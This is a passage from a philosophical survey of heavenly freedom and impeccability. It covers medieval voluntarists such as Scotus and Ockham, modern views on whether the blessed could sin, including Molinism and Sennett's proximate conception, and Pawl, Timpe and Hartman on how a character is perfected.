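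Buch also quotes Scotus's objection to basing freedom on knowledge. Scotus says that if the will were free only because reason, with its limited knowledge, could judge either way, its freedom would be "miserable." People would owe this freedom to a defect, and it would presumably shrink as they learned more, leaving them with the least of it in heaven, where their knowledge is greatest.

### The blindfold

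In a passage that Hagedorn sets out, Scotus compares the blessed to someone wearing a blindfold. The wearer cannot see, but he has not lost his sight, because the blindfold only stops him from using it. Even if the blindfold were permanent, he would still have the power of sight. In Scotus's terms, he would have a remote power to see but not a proximate one.

The blessed likewise keep the power to sin, but God, by a free decree, permanently stops them from using it. Nothing in their own wills prevents them from sinning. It is therefore not absolutely impossible for them to sin, but it is impossible given that God has decided to prevent it forever.

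Olivi's God makes people less ready to sin, whereas Scotus's God leaves their wills as they are and blocks one use of them. Scotus could not explain the sinlessness of the blessed by a habit instead, because a weak habit would leave them able to sin, and he thinks a habit strong enough to make sin impossible would enslave them. In his view, people use their habits and are not subject to them. A patient man finds it easy to keep calm, but he still decides whether to draw on his patience. If his patience determined what he did, he would be subject to a habit that he ought to control. The same objection seems to apply to Sennett's proposal that characters formed on earth keep the blessed from sinning.

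Scotus thinks that a person's will is prior to her habits, since she directs them, but that God is prior to her will, which depends on him as its cause. He concludes that God can, without harming her freedom, fix her will on the good so that the opposite act is not in her power. Similarly, an army captain keeps his command when he takes orders from the general, though he would lose it if he took orders from his own soldiers.

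But the captain is not free to disobey the general, and Hagedorn objects to Scotus on similar grounds. If someone ties a man permanently to a chair, the man is not free to walk, even though he still has the power to walk. It makes no difference whether God or another person tied him there. Hagedorn therefore thinks Scotus is wrong to say that the constraint does not limit the freedom of the blessed.

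Scotus could reply that God, unlike a man with a rope, made the will he restrains and, on the usual medieval view, acts along with it in everything it does. If this does not make people unfree on earth, one might ask why it should do so in heaven. But Scotus himself gives a reason. Buch quotes him as saying that a created will can either act together with the first cause, God, or not do so. Scotus uses this power to explain why creatures are responsible for sin and God is not. In heaven God has blocked its use, at least where sin is concerned.

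If anything, the comparison with the chair understates the problem for Scotus. The man in the chair can still want to walk, decide to walk and strain against the ropes. But a person can sin simply by willing something wrong, so God has to stop the blessed from even deciding to sin. They would never feel a restraint and may be perfectly content, as a man may sit happily in a chair without noticing that he can't leave it, but it does not follow that they are free to do otherwise. Still, the man in the chair is free to read or talk, and Hagedorn's objection does not show that the blessed are unfree in choices that have nothing to do with sin.

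Buch reports that Scotus elsewhere gives a more attractive picture of the blessed, comparing the ways people find rest to the ways bodies come to rest. The blessed rest in God immovably, like stones and metals deep in the earth. Good people in this life are like a heavy object on the surface, which something could still shift. Someone in mortal sin is like a man lying down on a ship, who is at rest relative to the ship but not to the world.

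On this view, God keeps the blessed where they belong. Neither side denies that this is good for them, but it is odd to compare a free being to a stone deep in the earth. Buch also cites a note in which Scotus says that the blessed, strictly speaking, receive their enjoyment of God and do not produce it, because no creature could reach God by its own power. William of Ockham's account makes the blessed even more passive.

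### Harclay, Ockham and Chatton

Hagedorn finds that the voluntarists after Olivi generally say that the blessed cannot sin because God acts on their wills from outside, or that the blessed are not free in the sense that we are, or both. Henry of Harclay, an English theologian who died in 1317, agreed with Olivi that the power to sin is essential to freedom. He held that the blessed person freely asks God to hold her will to the good, like Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without going to them.

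This improves on the man in the chair, because nobody has imposed the restraint on her. But she is still not free to sin while it lasts. If she can withdraw her request for it, she could sin as soon as she had done so. If she cannot, only the original request was free, and God holds her to it whatever she would now choose.

Ockham, a Franciscan who died in 1347, gives two accounts of how God keeps the blessed from sinning. In one, God alone causes their love of God, so they do not produce it themselves. The other relies on the medieval belief that no creature can act unless God cooperates. In the Book of Daniel, three men walk unharmed in a blazing furnace. Someone who held this belief could say that the fire kept its power to burn but God withheld his cooperation. In the same way, God could leave the blessed with the power to sin and withhold the cooperation that any sinful act would need.

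These accounts have different weaknesses. God can prevent a person from doing something, such as hating him, by withholding his cooperation. But she arguably needs no cooperation to stop loving him, so she could still fall away like that. If God alone causes her love, it will last as long as he wants it to, but it is doubtful that the love is her own doing. A doctor can make a patient smile by stimulating a nerve in her face, but she is not smiling at anyone. Ockham could answer that love, unlike the movement of a muscle, includes what a person wants, so a person whose love God causes really would love him.

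Ockham does not claim that she would love God freely, though, and he admits that the blessed are not free to love or hate God. This is more candid than Scotus's position, but it gives up Augustine's view that the blessed are freer because they cannot sin. On Ockham's account, they have no freedom in the act that matters most in heaven.

Walter Chatton, a Franciscan contemporary of Ockham who died in 1343, denied, like Scotus, that a habit could make the blessed unable to sin. A voluntarist would deny this because a habit makes an act come easily, but someone who finds an act easy can still decide against it. Chatton relies instead on God's promise to keep the blessed from sin, since God keeps his promises.

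God's promise gives the blessed a reason to be confident about the future, which they would lack if they knew only what he was doing for them now. But it leaves open how God keeps it. A girl whose father has promised not to let her run into the road may be sure that she won't. He still has to hold her hand, lock the gate or persuade her to stay, and these leave her with very different amounts of freedom.

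| Thinker | What God does | What power the person keeps | Whether she is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivi | Gives her a habit of grace that removes the readiness to sin | The remote power to sin | Yes, but she is freer than on earth only in a different sense of "free" |
| Scotus | Permanently blocks the use of the power to sin | The remote power, as a blindfolded man keeps his sight | Yes, according to Scotus; Hagedorn disagrees |
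| Harclay | Holds her will to the good at her own request | The power to sin, which she cannot use | She makes the request freely |
| Ockham | Causes her love of God by himself, or withholds cooperation from sinful acts | The power to sin, without the cooperation it needs | Not free to love God or to hate him |
| Chatton | Keeps his promise to preserve her from sin | The power to sin, since no habit could remove it | Her own will does not make her certain not to sin; God's faithfulness does |

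### Porete and the surrender of the will

These five theologians all leave the blessed with their own wills, which God then has to dispose, restrain or move. Marguerite Porete, a mystic who was burned as a heretic in Paris in 1310, has a more drastic answer. She thinks that the person gives up her will, and from then on God wills in her. Someone with no will of her own cannot sin, so God does not need to hold her back, and the objection about the chair no longer applies.

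But Sennett's worry about identity becomes more pressing here, because people lose their own wills and not just their freedom. If God does all the willing, it is hard to say what the blessed woman contributes to loving God, beyond being the person in whom it happens. This probably would not trouble Porete, who sees clinging to one's own will as a kind of bondage. Still, the woman has to give up her will while she has one, and if she does so freely, that is the last act of her own free will. Like Harclay's account, Porete's depends on a free act that the person cannot later take back.

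## Heavens in which the blessed still could sin

Most of the voluntarists thought that the blessed keep the power to sin but that God stops them from using it. A few writers think God leaves them free to use it, and that anyone who does may lose heaven.

The idea goes back at least to the third century, when the Alexandrian theologian Origen suggested in *On the Principles* that an immortal soul might, over endless ages, fall from the highest good to the lowest evil and rise again. Augustine describes this as a theory that souls alternate endlessly between happiness and misery at fixed periods, and he thinks the Church had good reason to condemn it. But Origen says only that such changes are possible. The Origen scholar Alfons Fürst stresses that Origen never claimed to know for certain about matters such as the soul's existence before birth or the final restoration of all things.

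Present-day defenders leave out the cycles but still hold that the blessed could sin. The philosopher John Donnelly, in *Heavenly Eviction* (2006), is puzzled that Christians use free will to explain evil on earth and then do without it in heaven. He thinks that the blessed keep their libertarian freedom and that God would evict anyone who misused it badly enough, either by annihilating them or by sending them to hell. He expects evictions to be rare, because people get into heaven by choosing well on earth, so they arrive with good habits, and they live among others who love God and their neighbours.

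Donnelly has to explain what sin would look like in a place without hunger, illness or injury. He says it would consist of attitudes such as pride and envy, which God can see even if they never hurt anybody. Suppose a widow arrives in heaven hoping to find her beloved husband and learns that God did not admit him. Donnelly says that she need not lose her place for being sad, or even angry. She would lose it only if her anger became a lasting resentment of God.

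The example makes eviction easy to imagine, but it implies more than the possibility of sin. Donnelly says that a merciful God would not evict anyone for a momentary lapse, which suggests that there are momentary lapses in heaven. The example also includes a widow who is very unhappy in heaven, at least for a time.

Theologian Thomas Jay Oord's *Free Will in Philosophical Theology*, a review of Timpe's book of the same name, contains a milder version of the view. Oord is drawn to a heaven in which saints keep growing and developing holy habits but could always misuse their freedom.

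Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, reaches a similar position by asking what makes freedom valuable. He thinks valuable freedom has to include the power to change one's mind between good and evil, so the blessed must keep what Plantinga calls significant freedom. On his view, God expels them if they use it to sin, so salvation is not necessarily permanent.

### The fall of Lucifer

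Donnelly and Matheson both appeal to a story that most Christians accept. Lucifer was an angel in heaven until he turned against God, and the archangel Michael drove him out. If an angel could sin in heaven and lose his place, they see no reason why a human could not. Donnelly also looks for support in the parables, though he admits that he may be picking texts to suit his case. In one, a king throws a badly dressed guest out of a wedding feast, which fits his view quite well. In another, the host keeps out five women who arrive too late, which fits less well because they were never inside.

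Augustine answered the argument from Lucifer by holding that the fallen angels had never been completely happy, because their happiness was going to end. Either they knew this and were afraid, or they were ignorant or in doubt about whether it would last. He was less sure how they had differed from the good angels. He considered that the good angels may have been assured of lasting happiness only after the others fell, and also that the devil may have refused to submit to God from the moment of his creation. On either view, Lucifer never had the happiness that the good angels have now. Augustine also took the Gospel to promise that the saints will be equal to the good angels, among whom, he said, no new devil will ever arise.

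This reply depends partly on how complete happiness is defined. If it includes certainty that it will last, nobody who has it can lose it. Still, the reply shows that the story alone does not settle the question, because Donnelly and Matheson also need the claim that the blessed will be no more secure than Lucifer was.

Matheson supports that claim by pointing out that Timpe, in the book that Oord reviewed, accepts that Christians cannot fully explain why a good angel chose evil. Matheson replies that something we cannot explain could happen again, even in heaven. Timpe holds that the blessed have reached a later stage in their relationship with God than Lucifer had, but Matheson thinks this doesn't rule out another fall. Old people cannot grow new teeth, he says, but if nobody could explain how babies grow them, we could not be sure that old people can't.

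The conclusion does not follow, because an event may lack a full explanation and still happen only under certain conditions. Physicists cannot say why one uranium atom decays today while its neighbour does not, yet they do not expect helium atoms to decay. Perhaps the first sin required a will that had not yet settled on the good. Matheson is right, though, that naming a later stage explains nothing. Timpe has to say what has changed in the blessed, and he says it is their character.

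### Augustine's argument from certainty

If the blessed could fall from heaven, it might not be heaven. Augustine compares Adam in Paradise with someone in bodily torment who knows that he will enjoy God for ever. Adam is far more comfortable, but he does not know whether his happiness will last, so Augustine thinks the suffering man is more blessed with respect to hope. He concludes that complete happiness requires both the unbroken enjoyment of God and the certainty that it will never end.

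Pawl and Timpe turn this into a comparison between two people in heaven who enjoy exactly the same things today. One knows that she will stay, and the other knows that he might be evicted. She is plainly happier. Heaven is supposed to be a state of ultimate happiness, so no one there could be happier than they are. The man who might be evicted could be happier, so he is not really in heaven.

The philosopher Thomas Flint pointed out to Pawl and Timpe that, in Catholic teaching, the blessed are happy in different degrees according to their merits. A woman on the lowest level could then be happier too, if she were on a higher one. Pawl and Timpe answer that Augustine's standard is the greatest happiness possible for a person with the character she has. But the damned might also meet that standard, so Pawl and Timpe suggest adding the requirement that the person be united with God.

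Matheson takes the argument seriously, since he has maintained elsewhere that heaven is the greatest possible place. He suggests that there may be a central tension in Christian theology, and that the concept of heaven may even be incoherent. He also sketches a way out that he does not find convincing. If sinning automatically ends a person's status as one of the redeemed, then none of the redeemed can be a sinner. But this only means that no one can be redeemed and a sinner at the same time. A redeemed person could still sin and lose that status, just as a bachelor can marry and stop being a bachelor.

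A better reply is that the comparison is unfair, because it gives both people the same joys and then adds certainty to one of them, as if certainty took nothing away. Donnelly and Matheson think it takes away a valuable kind of freedom. If they are right, the woman who is certain of staying lacks something the man has, and it is not obvious that she is better off. Augustine would answer that insecurity spoils the other joys. Writing against philosophers who thought that souls return to misery again and again, he asks who could love wholeheartedly someone he expected to have to abandon. But those souls were bound to fall, while Donnelly's face only a small risk, and people marry wholeheartedly even though some marriages fail.

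Heaven lasts for ever, so small risks add up. Suppose that one of the blessed has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in each century, however long she has been there. After a million centuries the chance that she has fallen is about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Defenders can avoid this if the risk shrinks fast enough. If it halved every century, as it might if her habits kept getting stronger, the total would never reach two in a million. This kind of heaven is therefore easier to defend on Oord's account, in which the blessed grow, than on Matheson's, in which unexplained sins could presumably happen at any time.

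The defender can also reply that someone can be certain she won't do something and still be able to do it. A host can be sure that she will not poison her guests tonight, even though there is bleach under the sink. If God knew that none of the blessed would ever sin, and told them so, they would have the certainty that Augustine asks for and keep the power to sin. This reply works only if nobody ever falls, since God could not truthfully assure someone who was going to fall. Oord can't use it, because as an open theist he thinks that not even God knows in advance everything that free people will do. Other defenders need to explain how God could guarantee that nobody falls without taking away the power to sin.

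### Middle knowledge

One explanation comes from Molinism, a theory of God's knowledge named after the sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina. Molinists think God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. They call this middle knowledge because it falls between two other kinds. The first is knowledge of necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, which God has whatever he decides to create. The second is knowledge of the actual world, such as that there are elephants, which he has because he decided to create it. Middle knowledge comes before God's decision, like the first kind, but concerns things that could have been otherwise, like the second.

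Its most important objects are conditionals of the form "if this person were in these circumstances, she would freely do this". Suppose that Ruth's sister once cheated her, that both of them are now in heaven, and that the following is true:

*If Ruth met her sister on her first day in heaven, she would freely refuse to forgive her.*

Suppose it is also true that if Ruth talked to their mother first, she would freely forgive her sister. God does not make either conditional true, but he knows both, so he arranges for Ruth to see her mother first. When the sisters meet, nothing forces Ruth to forgive. She could refuse, though God knows that she won't.

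If God does this for all of the blessed at every moment, no one in heaven will ever sin, although everyone there has libertarian freedom. God could also promise them that they will stay. But the blessed are not impeccable, because they are still able to sin.

The account also assumes that for each of the blessed there is always some situation in which she would freely do right, and that these situations are compatible, since they involve other people. Timpe (2018), in *'Upright, Whole, and Free'*, does not think this should worry Molinists much, because they already make comparable assumptions. A harder question is why God did not arrange earthly life in the same way. Molinists can say that the true conditionals about what people on earth would freely do may not have allowed it.

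### The guarded husband

Pawl and Timpe's main objection is a dilemma. The characters of the blessed either leave it possible for them to sin or make it impossible.

If the characters of the blessed still leave them able to sin, Pawl and Timpe think that the blessed lack the perfection they are supposed to have. They imagine a man called Smith who is prone to adultery. His wife knows exactly which circumstances would lead him to commit it, or even to decide to, and she makes sure that he is never in them. She does the same for theft and every other sin. As long as she is watching, Smith does nothing wrong, but he has not become a good man, just as a coward does not become brave because somebody keeps him away from the front. If the characters of the blessed already rule out sin, God has no need to choose their circumstances to prevent it, and middle knowledge is not needed to explain why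 they never sin.

The example is persuasive partly because Smith is so bad. By contrast, nobody would call a woman a liar if she would lie only under torture, or think her less honest because heaven has no torturers. If the blessed are like her, God has much less to arrange, and it seems natural to call them good. They would still be imperfect, but Timpe accepts that a Molinist who thinks perfection is too much to ask for has no reason to reject the arranged heaven.

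The dilemma also does not show that the blessed lack freedom, since Pawl and Timpe say only that Smith is not perfect. Whether he is free to be unfaithful depends on how his wife guards him. If she keeps him away from every woman he could have an affair with, he has no choice to make. If she lets him meet such women, but only on evenings when she knows that he would turn them down, he does have a choice, and he makes it himself each time. A Molinist can say that God guards the blessed in this second way. They would then be able to sin but would freely refrain, which would solve the problem that Kittle thought fatal for people who identify free will with having a choice.

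A person whose circumstances are arranged therefore seems to be free in each choice, even if the arrangement is not enough to make them virtuous. It is less clear whether they are also free in the life that these choices make up. Suppose a salesman knows that a customer buys when she is tired and refuses when she is rested, so he calls only in the evening. Every purchase is her own decision, but it is largely up to him that she buys so much. In the same way, it would be largely up to God that the blessed never sin. Many Christians would welcome that conclusion, since they already think that heaven owes its purity to God.

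Timpe has two more basic objections, both to middle knowledge itself. One is that nothing seems to make the conditionals true. If God never lets Ruth meet her sister on the first day, Ruth never refuses to forgive her, so no refusal makes it true that she would have refused. God does not make it true either, and Ruth's character cannot guarantee it if the refusal would be free in the libertarian sense. Flint, a leading Molinist, accepts that nobody causes such conditionals to be true and does not think they need a cause. Timpe disagrees, but allows that the argument may have reached a stalemate.

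Timpe's other objection resembles the Consequence Argument. Ruth has no say over the circumstances God puts her in. According to Timpe, she also has no say over what she would do in them, since that was already true before God created her. So she has no say over what she does. Molinists can reject the second step by saying that if Ruth were to act differently, a different conditional would have been true all along. If Timpe is right, though, God's choice of circumstances is not what makes her unfree. His argument applies equally to life on earth, where the same kind of conditional would cover everything anyone does.

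## A character fixed by earlier free choices

Smith's wife could stop watching him if he became a man who could not bring himself to be unfaithful. Most people are already like this about a few wrongs. A kind woman asked to poison her neighbour's dog will probably say that she couldn't, and nobody thinks she is less free because of it. Perhaps the blessed are like this about every sin. But someone made kind by a hypnotist seems less free than someone who became kind by her own efforts. Sennett therefore argues that the blessed are free because they formed their own characters on earth, through choices that nothing determined.

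He calls this the Proximate Conception of freedom. He intends it for libertarians who accept the Consequence Argument but still feel that people sometimes act freely when their characters leave them no alternative.

### When an act becomes settled

Sennett accepts the Consequence Argument, which concludes that nobody would have any say over their acts if determinism were true, and he asks exactly what it rules out. The argument traces an act back to a time when the person could not influence anything, such as the year before her birth. It does not work if the act traces back only to something she freely did.

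To make this precise, he distinguishes two ways an event can be determined. An event is remotely determined if the laws of nature and the state of the world at any earlier time, however distant, entail that it will happen. It is proximately determined if the laws and the state of the world immediately beforehand entail it. Once the laws and the state of the world guarantee an event, it stays guaranteed until it happens, so every remotely determined event is also proximately determined. But some events may be settled only at a late stage, and these are proximately but not remotely determined.

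Suppose nothing determines whether a parachutist will jump. Once she jumps, gravity determines that she will come down. Her descent is then proximately determined but not remotely determined, and it is up to her that it happens. Sennett thinks an act can have the same structure.

| When the laws and the state of the world guarantee the act | Sennett's terms | Whether the act can be free |
|---|---|---|
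| At every earlier time | Remotely determined | No |
| Only from some point onwards | Proximately determined, remotely undetermined | Yes, if an earlier undetermined free act by the same person lies behind it |
| At no earlier time | Proximately undetermined | Yes, if it is up to the person |

The words "by the same person" are essential. If the only undetermined events behind a woman's act were the decay of an atom and a decision her mother made, she would have no more control over it than if everything had been determined before she was born.

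The Consequence Argument rules out freedom only for the acts in the first row. It leaves open whether the acts in the second row are free, and some libertarians deny that they are.

### Luther and the citizens of *Brave New World*

According to a famous story, the Protestant reformer Martin Luther refused to take back his teachings before an imperial assembly at Worms with the words "Here I stand; I cannot do otherwise." Sennett notes that Luther may never have said this but finds the idea behind it compelling. Luther's convictions left him no other course, and Sennett regards the refusal as free partly for that reason.

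Sennett agrees with compatibilists that a determined act is free only if it comes from the person's own character, but he denies that this is enough. If Luther had been brainwashed into his convictions, he would have refused to recant just as sincerely, but not freely.

Sennett's other example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a government uses genetic manipulation to give almost all its citizens the characters it wants. They choose the lives the government intended for them, however menial, and want nothing else. Nobody needs to threaten them, and their actions express their characters as fully as Luther's refusal expressed his. Yet readers usually see them as thoroughly unfree, as Sennett thinks Huxley certainly intended. The difference from Luther is in how they came to have their characters.

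A compatibilist might answer that Luther got his character in an acceptable way, from an ordinary upbringing. But Sennett argues that the events of an upbringing cannot be enough to make it acceptable, because the same events could have been part of a manipulation. For example, a bedtime story about obedience is harmless if a father happens to pick it, but sinister if a ministry has picked it for every child in the country. So the compatibilist also has to describe the circumstances of the upbringing, and then what led to them. That account either ends in an undetermined free choice by the person herself or goes back to a time before she was born. In the second case, the Consequence Argument applies to her, as it does to Huxley's citizens.

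Sennett admits that this is far too brief, and that he is writing for people who already find the Consequence Argument convincing. Compatibilists can reasonably reply that someone designed the citizens' characters for his own purposes, while nobody did that to most of us, even if our upbringing determined what we became. This reply is harder to make for a compatibilist who thinks that God planned everyone's character. That person would have to say that the plan is harmless because God, unlike Huxley's government, wants what is good for each person.

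Sennett has an ordinary kind of self-formation in mind. A woman may be honest today because she decided to tell the truth at several important moments in her youth, perhaps after some agonising. Each time it became a little easier, until she did it without thinking. Her character now determines that she tells the truth, but she could not have acquired it without choosing honesty when she could have chosen otherwise. The philosopher Robert Kane, who developed a similar view in more detail, calls such choices self-forming actions.

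No evil is possible in heaven if the blessed have finished forming their characters and those characters lead only to good acts. But the blessed are free only because they once made undetermined choices, and those choices made evil possible on earth. Sennett can therefore accept both the traditional heaven and the free will defence. He also needs to show that heaven does not lack the good that is meant to justify God in permitting evil. He suggests that this good may be the ability to become, and to be, the person one chooses to be, which would belong both to people on earth, who are still becoming that person, and to the blessed, who already are.

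Sennett calls his view a kind of compatibilism because it allows determined acts to be free. Pawl and Timpe think the label is wrong, since on Sennett's view nobody could be free if everything had always been determined. They accept most of the rest of his view, but unlike him, they think the characters of the blessed leave some choices open.

### How character rules out an act

Pawl and Timpe think that a person's character affects her decisions in two ways. It influences what she sees as a reason and how much weight she gives each one.

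They report that neither of them could choose to torture an innocent child for a nickel. They do not see a nickel as a good reason to hurt anyone, and they care far more about the child's welfare. If they were greedier, even a tiny gain might look like a good reason. If they were less compassionate, the child's suffering might count for less. They do not think they lack anything by being unable to do this, and they think they would be worse people if they could.

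Their other example is a woman called Teresa, who is now unable to swindle a homeless shelter to pay for a luxurious holiday. She might once have been open to the idea, and nothing determined that she would stop being open to it. She could have made choices that formed her character differently, so that the plan would not have sounded too bad to her. But as she became more just and less fond of luxury, the holiday attracted her less and the needs of the poor mattered more to her, until the thought of stealing from them became too repugnant to act on. In Sennett's terms, her honesty towards the shelter is proximately determined but remotely undetermined.

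Timpe adds a principle he calls the reasons-constraint on free choice. Under this principle, a person who has no motivating reason to do something at a given time cannot freely choose to do it then. The inability is psychological. Teresa knows how to falsify the accounts and nobody is watching, but given her whole state of mind at that moment, she cannot freely choose to do it.

This partly answers Scotus and Chatton, who both denied that a habit could make anyone unable to sin. A patient man can decide not to draw on his patience, but he needs some reason to lose his temper. Even a voluntarist can accept this. Derk Pereboom and Leigh Vicens (2015), in another review of Timpe's book, describe a voluntarist account of the first sin on which Satan knew that rebelling was unjust but saw some benefit for himself, such as more power. If he had seen no benefit, his rebellion would have made no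 sense.

But Teresa's case does not quite fit the principle. She would presumably still enjoy the holiday, so she has a very weak reason to steal. To explain why she cannot do it, Pawl and Timpe need the further claim that people cannot choose an option that seems to them so much worse than the alternative. This is plausible for monstrous acts but less so for small ones, such as telling a flattering lie or enjoying a rival's failure, which tempt even very good people. Timpe sets aside weakness of will, in which people do what they think is worse. A perfect character would have to exclude that too, so it would need a firm will as well as good values.

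The nickel example shows convincingly that a character can rule out an act, but it doesn't show that the person formed that character freely. Most people probably never had to work at being unable to torture children, and owe that inability to their parents or to natural pity. By Sennett's standard, someone whose gentleness came entirely from others would not be free in refraining from cruelty. This sounds odd, but Sennett can soften it because he requires only that a person's free choices partly form her character. A man with a gentle upbringing may later have had chances to harden himself and not taken them.

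Cowan, a compatibilist, objects that this history of free choices is unnecessary. In *Heavenly Freedom*, Pawl and Timpe (2013) quote and fully accept his explanation that the blessed do not sin because their perfect characters keep them from wanting to. They disagree with him about whether the blessed must also have been free, at some earlier time, to develop different characters. Cowan points out that God was never able to sin but is still free, and he thinks God's freedom is a model for ours. In his view, Pawl and Timpe beg the question by requiring this earlier freedom of human beings but not of God.

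Pawl and Timpe reply that God has his character essentially, while a creature needs time to develop a character that makes it unable to sin. They also hold that God never changes and is outside time, so there was no earlier stage at which he could have been different. This explains why God has no history of character formation, but not why a creature's history must include undetermined choices, since an all-powerful God could apparently create a woman who had a perfect character from her first moment. To show that she would not be free, Pawl and Timpe have to rely on something like the contrast between Luther and Huxley's citizens.

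Their account does narrow the gap that Augustine left between God and the blessed, because the blessed would owe their goodness partly to themselves.

### The gap at death

Teresa has become unable to rob a homeless shelter, but she may still be short with her brother and vain about her garden. People seem to become incapable of sins a few at a time, and hardly anyone can have become incapable of all of them by the time they die.

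Nagasawa, Oppy and Trakakis (2004) argue in *Salvation in Heaven?* that, if even the slightest faults count, it is very unlikely that any human being would freely choose only the good for any length of time. In a passage that Pawl and Timpe quote, Nagasawa, Oppy and Trakakis apply this thought to Sennett. They find it implausible that anyone has ever died with a character that made evil choices logically impossible, or that anyone's free choices during life could be the sole source of every trait that will affect her choices in heaven.

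The second point is aimed at a stronger view than Sennett's, since he does not say that free choices are the sole source of anyone's character. The first point is also stronger than it needs to be, because Timpe claims only that sin is psychologically impossible for the blessed. But if "logically" is replaced with "psychologically", the point still seems true of nearly everyone who has ever died.

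Sennett says he has often been asked whether his view implies that very few people reach heaven, and he thinks it does not. On his account, God supplies at death whatever a person's character still lacks, provided she has spent her life deliberately trying to build a good one. By establishing that pattern, people are "giving God permission to fill in the gap". Sennett grants that the idea needs a fuller theological treatment than he gives it.

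How well this works depends on the size of the gap. If a dying novelist finishes nine of ten chapters and asks a friend to write the last one from her notes, the book is still hers. If she leaves only an opening paragraph, her permission means that her friend does her no wrong by finishing the book, but he is its author. Sennett's proposal therefore suits people who were nearly saints better than others. A pattern of choices also may not amount to permission, since someone who has worked at honesty for forty years may never have wanted to lose her pride. The thief crucified beside Jesus seems to have had no such pattern.

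Nagasawa and colleagues object that if God helps perfect the blessed, he could have done the same for people on earth. Sennett can answer that God only completes what a person has begun. This explains why God doesn't perfect someone who has never tried to be good, but not why he waits until death to perfect someone who began trying at twenty.

On what Timpe calls the Zap view, God simply gives people a perfect character at or after death, regardless of what they have done. Timpe reports that the philosopher Neal Judisch denies that God can do this. Timpe leaves that question open, but thinks that God's doing this would undermine the person's freedom. The philosopher Stewart Goetz accepts a view of this sort. He denies that free will is good in itself, so he does not find its absence from heaven puzzling.

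Pawl and Timpe prefer to fill the gap with purgatory, where a person could go on forming her character after death. They point out that purgatory is already a traditional doctrine, so nobody has to invent it to rescue the theory. They have in mind Dante's *Purgatorio*, in which souls rid themselves of their vices before they enter heaven. Timpe quotes the farewell near the end of the climb, when Dante's guide, Virgil, tells him that his will is now "upright, free, and whole" and that it would be a mistake not to follow his own impulses. Dante can now do whatever he likes because he no longer has any bad desires.

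Souls can freely form their characters in purgatory only if they still have real choices to make there. That is hard to reconcile with Aquinas's view that death fixes the will. If death fixes only a person's basic direction, souls could still choose how to get rid of lesser faults, but those choices would form only part of their characters.

### God working alone or with the person

*Heavenly Freedom and Two Models of Character Perfection* (Hartman 2021) compares two general models. On the unilateral model, which Sennett's proposal exemplifies, God alone corrects every defect in a person's character, presumably in an instant. On the cooperative model, which purgatory exemplifies, God gives her the help she needs to improve her own character through free choices, and the process continues after death until she is perfect. Hartman assumes that such choices are undetermined and that freedom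 in heaven is valuable, and he asks which model would give the blessed more of that freedom.

Hartman's hard case for the unilateral model is a woman he calls Jenny. She has a bad character, and on her deathbed a friend tells her about Jesus. She repents, trusts in him and soon dies. Hartman supposes that she did nothing earlier in life that could count as a start on her perfect character, or that she did such things without knowing they were forming her character, or that a severe trauma later destroyed whatever good they had done. If God then replaces her vices with perfect virtues, her goodness looks like God's doing and not hers. Her case is easy for the cooperative model, because on that model she can still make many free choices in purgatory.

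Hartman argues that Jenny could be free on both models, because they differ only in degree. Even on the cooperative model, nobody acquires virtue alone. Parents and teachers give children most of their true moral beliefs and train their desires, and friends and role models continue to shape them later. A child soldier whose commanders control him with fear and drugs may be unable to become virtuous. So even the virtues a person has worked for are partly gifts.

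Second, a person can deserve some credit even for virtues that God gives her all at once. Jenny could have refused God's offer, and accepting it was good and difficult. She could also foresee, at least roughly, that accepting would change her, since she was sorry for what she had done and trusted God to guide her from then on. Hartman compares her to someone who freely takes a pill that she can expect to make her virtuous. He thinks such a person deserves some praise for the virtue as well as for taking the pill.

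Cases of blame, like Kittle's drunk driver, give the comparison some support. If someone took a pill that she knew would make her cruel, we would blame her for her cruelty. It would be strange if people could be responsible for the character a pill gave them only when the results were bad. But how responsible they are depends on what they could foresee. Jenny can expect to become a better woman, but she may have little idea that she will lose the ambition she built her life around.

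Hartman's second case is Tammy, a Christian who makes great moral progress over a long life. If God perfected both women unilaterally, they would enter heaven equally good, but Tammy would have contributed far more to her own goodness. Hartman thinks an act that flows from character is freer the more responsible the person is for that character, so Tammy would be much freer in heaven than Jenny. On the cooperative model, both could make many more free choices in purgatory, so both would be freer in heaven than if God perfected them unilaterally. Hartman concludes that God has a reason to prefer the cooperative model.

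He claims only that this is one reason among others. If people in purgatory can still give up their relationship with God, someone who died saved might be lost, or might stay in purgatory forever. The unilateral model avoids this risk. But Hartman mentions the worry that nobody could remain the same person through such a sudden and complete change of character. If that is right, the unilateral model would not get anyone to heaven, because the perfect woman who arrived there would not be Jenny.

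Hartman supports his second argument with the philosopher Richard Swinburne's remark that if responsibility is a good thing, "the more of it the better". Taken by itself, this proves too much, because it would give God a reason to help people in purgatory as little as possible and let them struggle for longer, so that they did more of the work themselves. Hartman can reply that their happiness also matters, and that nobody would get far without help. But then he is balancing two goods, and the right balance could differ from person to person. He allows for this when he says the best arrangement might be a mixed one, in which God perfects some people with their cooperation and others without it.

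### The charge of Pelagianism

If people reach heaven by forming good characters, they may seem to earn their place there. Christians call this view Pelagianism, after Pelagius, a contemporary of Augustine, and regard it as a heresy. Pawl and Timpe note that people often misdescribe him. Pelagius counted human nature itself as a grace from God, so he did not think people could do good without any grace. But he denied that fallen people need a further grace to turn to God.

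Pawl and Timpe answer that their account only requires a person's free cooperation to play some part in forming her character. Cooperation is necessary for a perfect character but far from sufficient. They take no side on whether people also cooperate in first receiving God's saving grace or whether God does that alone. A Christian who thinks conversion is entirely God's work could therefore still accept that the convert has a part in forming her character afterwards.

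Hartman also gives the person a part in conversion, but says God's grace has to come first and make it possible for her to accept. He thinks this avoids Pelagianism as the Council of Orange defined it in 529. Someone might still object that Jenny would have something to boast about, contrary to Saint Paul's letter to the Ephesians, which says salvation is a gift "so that no one may boast". Hartman imagines that Jim has fallen onto a narrow ledge and Samantha pulls him up with a rope. Jim then congratulates himself on saving his own life because he held on. He did hold on, but most of the credit is Samantha's and he ought to thank her.

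The other half of the charge is that the account makes God less powerful, since people can apparently give themselves good characters that God cannot give them. Pawl and Timpe reply that God could give every one of us a perfect character this minute, but not while keeping us free. They think this takes nothing away from God's power, because being all-powerful does not include doing what is logically impossible, such as drawing a square circle.

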